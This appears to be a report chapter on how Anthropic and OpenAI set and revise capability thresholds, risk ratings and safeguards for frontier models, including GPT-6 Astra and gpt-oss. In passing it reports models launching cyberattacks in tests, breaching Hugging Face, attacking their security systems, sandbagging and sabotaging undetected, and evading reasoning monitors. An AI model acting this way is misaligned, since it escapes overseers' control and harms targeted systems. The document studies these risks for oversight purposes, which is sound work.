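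A higher class protects people only while its safeguards are running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for contractors' traffic from May 2025, the month it introduced them, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious item in that month's report. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but for eleven months their traffic lacked a safeguard that the model's correctly assigned class required.

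### When the tests ran out

Later Claude models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It calls this position a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic also supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and developers release stronger models before such a study ends.

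The threshold for automated AI research had the same problem. From March 2025, its lower step, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. In effect, it was doing much of the work required for the higher class even though it kept the model in the lower one.

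By then, most of the tests of autonomous work had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one model from the next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the finding rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. People who use a model every day are well placed to judge whether it could replace a junior colleague. But they also work for the company whose duties depend on the answer, and 16 people is a small sample for a safety classification.

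METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR (2026) still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. A classification can be correct even if the developer hasn't shown that it is, and an evidence bar exists to prevent developers from relying on such classifications.

### Version 3.0

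Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and kept the ASLs only as names for safeguards already in use. It no longer listed required controls in advance for more capable models, a practice Anthropic had come to consider too rigid.

For each capability threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The second list usually calls for "a strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting it unilaterally. Crossing a threshold therefore no longer guarantees that the company will produce the evidence it considers necessary.

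Williams and Freund are most concerned about the loss of the pause commitment, because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already thought a pause unlikely, and they point out that the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections.

In version 3.0, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without giving a reason. Cyberattacks, which the old policy had only kept under assessment, are absent as well, so the scale assigns no class to any of these hazards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threat models.

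### The old and new thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 changed the threshold for automated research.

| Threshold | March 2025 | February 2026 (version 3.0) | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Does all the work of an entry-level researcher; a higher step covers dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation |
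| Novel weapons | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | Significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team with experts to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | Replaces scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In version 3.4, progress has "doubled" when effective computation grows as much in one year as it normally would in two. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make their methods three times as efficient, so that effective computation grows ninefold. Progress would then have doubled if effective computation grew 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not count by itself, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

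Anthropic compares the current rate with two others, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help:

current rate ≥ 2 × the higher of those two rates

Suppose capabilities once rose by 10 points a year on some index, but research has since become harder, and without AI they would now rise by only 5. If AI keeps the rate at 10, it has doubled the pace of progress, but the company has still not reached the threshold, which is 20. Anthropic chose this threshold because it should mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady rate might not lead to one.

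Mowshowitz worries that the new wording for novel weapons considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and ignores other ways of helping. A model that greatly sped up a team that already had such an expert might have counted in February but not in July. However, the new wording also covers more weapons, because Anthropic lowered the required damage from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to a comparable level.

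The new text also sets a fixed baseline: what the team could do if the best AI models available were those from 2023. This prevents Anthropic from shrinking the measured effect of a new model by comparing it with a more recent one.

### From "very low" to "low"

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover its released models and some it uses only internally, and give each main threat an overall rating. The ratings take safeguards into account, so they describe residual risk. An ASL-3 model can be rated "low" because its classifiers work.

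In the report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The threat is that a model with wide access inside an important organisation sabotages its work, for instance by corrupting the training of later models, and so makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides misalignment into known and unknown forms, and the unknown forms into those that appear in most situations and those that appear only in particular ones. Mowshowitz sets out how it breaks down the risk from each:

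risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The last factor can greatly change the result. If a developer believes its monitoring stops 90% of the harm when it stops only 50%, the true risk is five times the estimate.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the higher rating to recent security incidents. Three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Mowshowitz adds that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic noticed this only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. He therefore questions the report's claim that monitoring would catch a seriously misaligned model.

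Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution. According to Mowshowitz, the report's argument supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. He agrees with the rating but not with all of the argument. In particular, he doubts that ruling out the eight listed routes to sabotage rules out all others.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an external review of this part of the report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

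The other ratings were no higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk from both novel and non-novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the rating for non-novel weapons had also worsened in retrospect because of the eleven months without classifiers.

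### Crossing the research threshold

The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that its central estimate was just below 2 and that it described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

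A difference of 0.03 means little when the uncertainty is so large. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's own estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold.

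METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

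Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the declaration from an amendment to the company's share prospectus. Anthropic based the declaration on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since Anthropic was grading a model in the system card and its own research in the amendment.

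Under version 3.4, a company in this position should have ambitious security projects under way, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and submit its Risk Reports to outside review. It must delay further work only in certain situations. For example, if Anthropic is about to build such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

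### Repairing thresholds or moving them

Critics can support the charge that Anthropic rewrites its scale as its models approach the next mark with a list of dates:

| Change | What was close at the time |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025: drops its promise to define tests for each level before building models at the level below | First use of ASL-3, in May 2025 |
| 14 May 2025: excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | First use of ASL-3, the same month |
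| 24 February 2026: removes the entry-level researcher threshold | Admission two weeks earlier that this threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| 8 July 2026: specifies that steady progress does not count, even if AI sustains it | Private estimate just below a factor of two |

Anthropic says it excluded insiders because the weapons threat involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. Its reason for no longer promising tests for the next level is that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It also says the research threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

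Some early thresholds were poor. The 2023 policy would have moved a model to ASL-3 for a modest ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later Anthropic said that this ability did not justify ASL-3, and that it had set the threshold so that it would have one while it learned more about the threats. If a developer could never correct such a mistake, it would have good reason to write only vague or very high thresholds.

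Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because an admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They first reacted badly to version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. The declaration of November 2026 fits Anthropic's argument, but Anthropic had already reduced the consequences of making one, so it is poor evidence of what the company would have done under the old rules.

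Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change or ignore a threshold that its model has crossed in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release. He would still like developers to honour a threshold even when they think the case should not count, because the purpose of setting thresholds in advance was to guard against rationalisation under pressure to release.

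The dates alone cannot settle the dispute, because a developer usually finds out that a threshold is vague when a model comes close to it, and honest and self-serving revisions would both happen then. The direction of the changes is more informative, but it is mixed. Anthropic lowered the damage required for novel weapons. It also allowed an expected doubling of progress to count, not only an observed one, and the November declaration relied on expectation.

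Removing the entry-level researcher threshold is the hardest change to defend as a repair. Anthropic could have reworded it, but instead left only a much higher threshold, close to the old upper one. In Version 3.0, Anthropic concedes that earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible. With such a threshold in place, Opus 4.6 and its successors could have triggered some duties while the company was still unsure whether they met the higher one.

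Boeing kept its hazard rating for MCAS as the system grew stronger, but it could not redefine "major". Anthropic controls both its ratings and their definitions. Whenever it revises a definition, it could grade its current models under the old and new wording and publish both results, so that others can judge the change more easily. In its own policy, Anthropic favours a more thorough solution, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

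## GPT-6 Astra: release of a model in OpenAI's top class

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after placing it in the top class of its own scale for dangerous abilities. The scale has two classes, High and Critical, and Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. The company had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

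Like Anthropic, OpenAI writes its own scale and grades its own models. Anthropic revised several thresholds as its models approached them. OpenAI kept its Critical threshold unchanged, accepted that Astra had crossed it, and argued that its safeguards made the model safe enough to release.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its scale in December 2023 and the second, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. The second version covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would far exceed the 50-casualty threshold in California's SB 53 but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI handles smaller harms through other policies.

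OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the risk it creates meets five tests:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can test for the ability.
- Severe: the harm could reach the level in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once the process had begun.

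The fourth criterion tests for a form of marginal risk, which excludes laptops and encyclopedias. Three groups of abilities meet all five tests. OpenAI lists others for further research, including help with nuclear weapons and long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction.

Each tracked group has two thresholds:

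| Abilities | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
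| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A High ability makes an existing danger considerably worse, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. Version 1 also had low and medium classes, which OpenAI dropped because they didn't affect what the company did.

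OpenAI must protect a High model against theft and, before releasing it, have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified them, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

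Safeguards do not affect a model's class, as with car functions under ISO 26262. OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could get from it. Staff assess safeguards separately, in a report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the measures against each, and the residual risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

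### If a competitor is less careful

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that strict filters on one model protect few people if attackers can get the same help from another, yet still hinder legitimate users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

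Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of misuse attempts, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 85% and still be more protective than the competitor. It would also have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but that becomes easier as the competitor gets more careless, because attackers can already use the competitor's less protected model.

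OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its posts about Astra's release. Even without it, the Safety Advisory Group considers what other companies have released when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI therefore measures some abilities against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, but judges residual risk against a baseline that changes with every competitor's release.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the duties of the High class

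In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The classification was precautionary, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted OpenAI's classification of the model but accused the company of omitting some of the safeguards required for that class. The missing safeguards were meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, according to the group. Fortune (2026) reported its claim that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

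The dispute is about two neighbouring cells in a table. One lists the safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity, including safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The other, on the risks, describes a model that could get around OpenAI's own monitoring, but only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project read the requirement as applying to every model in the class. OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex.

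The Midas Project's reading fits the list of safeguards better, because the list does not include the condition about autonomy, but OpenAI's reading makes sense of the explanation beside the list. Elsewhere, for long-range autonomy, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked group. This does not settle the question, because it could apply to all such models or only to the autonomous ones.

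In practice, the two readings differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. According to an appendix to the framework, one way to show that the risk from misalignment is low enough is to provide evidence that the model cannot act autonomously. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have had to provide that evidence, or other safeguards, before using the model widely inside the company. Under OpenAI's reading, it would have to do so only once someone had found that the model had long-range autonomy.

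OpenAI gave its clarification in the report on the same model for which its duties were in dispute, which is a poor time for a developer to interpret its own rule. A court might also struggle to apply the rule. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards for internal use. Some also thought that OpenAI's models might already have crossed the company's own red lines. OpenAI had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It said the model could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself.

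### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

By August, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards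 in place, as the framework required.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. The extra monitoring used about a fifth as much computation as the work being monitored. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current framework, which it would revise.

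On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets "given only a high level desired goal".

The evidence came from benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored perfectly on one benchmark, but its training might have included some of the problems. OpenAI therefore built a second test from more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the expert assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions the model met, but its summary closely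 follows the first.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are a small sample of these, so OpenAI had some room to argue for the lower class. It chose the higher one, accepting delays and the cost of more safeguards. That choice is therefore better evidence of good faith than rating Astra only High would have been.

It is less clear whether OpenAI halted development as the framework instructed. Between 7 August and 1 September, it paused much of its work on Astra but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. If the duty to halt began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical class, OpenAI only partly complied, unless its new requirements already served as the missing Critical standard. If the duty began with the formal finding, it had no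 effect, because OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

A developer could therefore avoid a formal halt by finishing its safeguards before it finished classifying the model. OpenAI slowed down well before the formal finding, but the framework would be stronger if it stated that "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the halt.

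### The safeguards and the release

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. Someone could use it to attack computer systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

Against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers and monitoring of accounts. It tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts, and each had the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one would get past the model's refusals is:

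1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

At the older model's rate, the result would be over 99%. This calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone, although real attempts are not independent and an attacker who gets past the refusals still has to get past the other safeguards.

OpenAI also restricted what customers could do. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released model could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but not with creating exploits. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) adds that OpenAI first released the model to some organisations and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for security researchers that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes.

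Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that these restrictions also stop some businesses and public agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems while AI-assisted attacks are increasing.

For the second danger, OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when given a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

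The evidence for these monitors is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI had seen this mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

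Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Monitoring during use and the model's good behaviour in tests were two of the main reasons to think the residual risk was acceptable, and OpenAI had found limits to both.

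### What the top class means if release is still possible

The Critical class describes what Astra can do without its safeguards. OpenAI based the release on residual risk, which also depends on who can use the model, which requests it refuses and how quickly someone can stop it. OpenAI could therefore class Astra as Critical and still judge it safe enough to sell.

Airliners with possible failures in the catastrophic class fly every day, because that class requires the strongest proof of safety but does not forbid the design. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own classes. According to its framework, reducing risk generally does not require reducing a model's abilities. For Astra, OpenAI held that the Critical class called for stronger safeguards, both during development and before release.

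On this view, a higher class means that the safeguards have to stop a larger share of the harm. Let H be the expected harm without safeguards and T the most harm the developer is willing to accept. Then:

share of harm that may get past the safeguards ≤ T / H

Suppose a developer accepts one expected death a year. If a High model would cause 100 deaths a year without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent 99% of them, rising to 99.99% for a Critical model that would cause 10,000.

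OpenAI has not published a value for T or a substitute for one. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk for both High and Critical models, and leaves the company to decide what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that the framework does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment as a result. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness across the industry, with all 12 companies scoring below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers scored what companies had written, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

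In OpenAI's defence, nobody has the accident records to support a figure like aviation's one in a billion, and a made-up number could give false confidence. But a standard can also be a design requirement, such as aviation's rule against single points of failure. OpenAI has adopted something close to that rule. The network controls it described on 18 August should prevent one compromised program from gaining unauthorised internet access by itself. If OpenAI wrote such requirements into the Critical class before it had a model to release, outsiders could check whether the model met them.

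Even without such a standard, the Critical class brought forward the safeguards, delayed the release and led OpenAI to tell the public about a dangerous ability before customers had it. But readers cannot tell from the class alone what evidence would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the model.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing revision

By early December 2026, more than three months after promising to revise the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had not published a third version. In May, it had published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The document contains risk tiers and a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But when introducing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

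OpenAI has meanwhile released more Critical models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its classifications:

| Abilities | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

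GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that is High in AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting this but does not expect its monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when they matter most. In some tests the new model was even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and he sees no plan to fix this. He doubts that either model deserves the Critical class in biology, but he is not confident. He would be more worried about this if they were not already Critical in cybersecurity.

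That is only partly reassuring, because not all safeguards against one danger work against another. Encrypting a model makes it harder to steal, whatever the thief wants it for, but a filter that recognises requests for hacking will not stop a question about a biological virus.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model completed the institute's simulated attack in all 12 attempts. The institute had turned the safeguards off, so the result supports OpenAI's classification but does not show how much an ordinary customer could do with the released model.

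GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are OpenAI's most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, but they have the same cyber class as GPT-6 Astra, Critical. That is the highest class on the scale, so OpenAI's next model will get it too, even if it is far better at breaking into computers.

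## OpenAI's gpt-oss: classification by worst plausible misuse

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra because it judged the model's safeguards to be strong enough. A year earlier, on 5 August 2025, it had released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose safeguards any user could remove. Anyone could download their weights (the billions of numbers a model learns in training) and run the models without going through OpenAI.

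OpenAI classified the larger gpt-oss model by the worst version of it that a capable adversary could plausibly make. This method excludes far-fetched uses that a worst-case rule would include, but the result depends on how much skill, money and time OpenAI assumes the adversary has.

### Why safeguards and instructions cannot set the class

A provider that keeps its weights private can filter requests, suspend abusive accounts and withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why none of these measures is reliable once the weights are public. Users can switch off any filters that come with the model and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can monitor what they ask it. People have already made thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled.

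Written instructions do not help either. OpenAI published a usage policy with gpt-oss, but a terrorist who downloads the model can ignore it.

The provider also cannot undo a mistake. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, an update made the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

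### OpenAI's test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make one version of gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, then checked whether either reached High, the lower class on its scale. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from High there and further training was unlikely to change that. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, which gives little information about a version that no longer refuses.

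OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, which it had rated below High. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which anyone could download.

| Tests | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
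| Professional-level hacking challenges | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No unaided successes, for this or any other model tested |

The altered biology model refused almost nothing and improved substantially on many tests, but human experts were still better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model mostly failed for general reasons such as poor time management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after the extra training.

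OpenAI had also reduced the amount of hazardous biology in the training data, a safeguard that users cannot simply switch off. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect, since gpt-oss was about as good at biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the reduction. Casper and colleagues report that other teams have had more success with this method.

The conclusion that the altered model was below High relies partly on o3's rating. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on finding errors in laboratory procedures, mattered a great deal. METR asked for clear criteria for the High class, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the altered model mostly scored below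 o3, but not how far either model was from High.

### The assumptions behind "plausible"

Wallace and colleagues consider an adversary with technical expertise, good computing infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars. They assume that this adversary could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This upper limit is sensible because a group that could train an equivalent model would gain little from downloading gpt-oss.

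The adversary is limited more by skill than by money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $4.2 million, which is within the adversary's assumed budget. The adversary lacks the knowledge to spend the money as OpenAI did, but that kind of knowledge spreads.

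OpenAI did not ask METR to consider adversaries with more resources than this. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but anyone could then download a more dangerous model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about deliberate misuse. It distinguishes four kinds of user, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user does not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards if a professional team has already removed them and shared the result. The relevant budget is therefore that of the best-funded group likely to publish its work, which may be far larger than a typical criminal's.

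The assessor must also decide which tools the adversary has and how many attempts it can make. OpenAI gave its altered models fairly simple tools and acknowledged that more elaborate software might have improved their results. It estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching privately for flaws in published code, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

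An adversary also has more time than the testers did. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, but people can work on a downloaded model for years, using cheaper chips and newer models. If an old estimate turns out to be too low, OpenAI can move gpt-oss to a higher class, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match, and this makes its estimate more cautious. But its training data for the dangerous skills was small and incomplete, so the study could have overestimated or underestimated the risk.

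### How a larger budget changes the class

Suppose a biology test has a maximum score of 100, and the High class starts at 60. A model scores 40 after an adversary spends $10,000 on altering it, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 8 points:

score = 40 + 8 × log₁₀(budget / $10,000)

If the developer assumes a budget of $1 million, the worst version of the model scores 56 and the model is below High. With a budget of $5 million, the worst version of the same model scores about 62 and the model is High. Someone could fairly describe either budget as "seven figures".

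The score reaches 60 at a budget of about $3.2 million. If the cost of the work halves every year, an adversary with $1 million will be able to afford it in about 20 months. The lower class would then be wrong, even if it had been correct at release.

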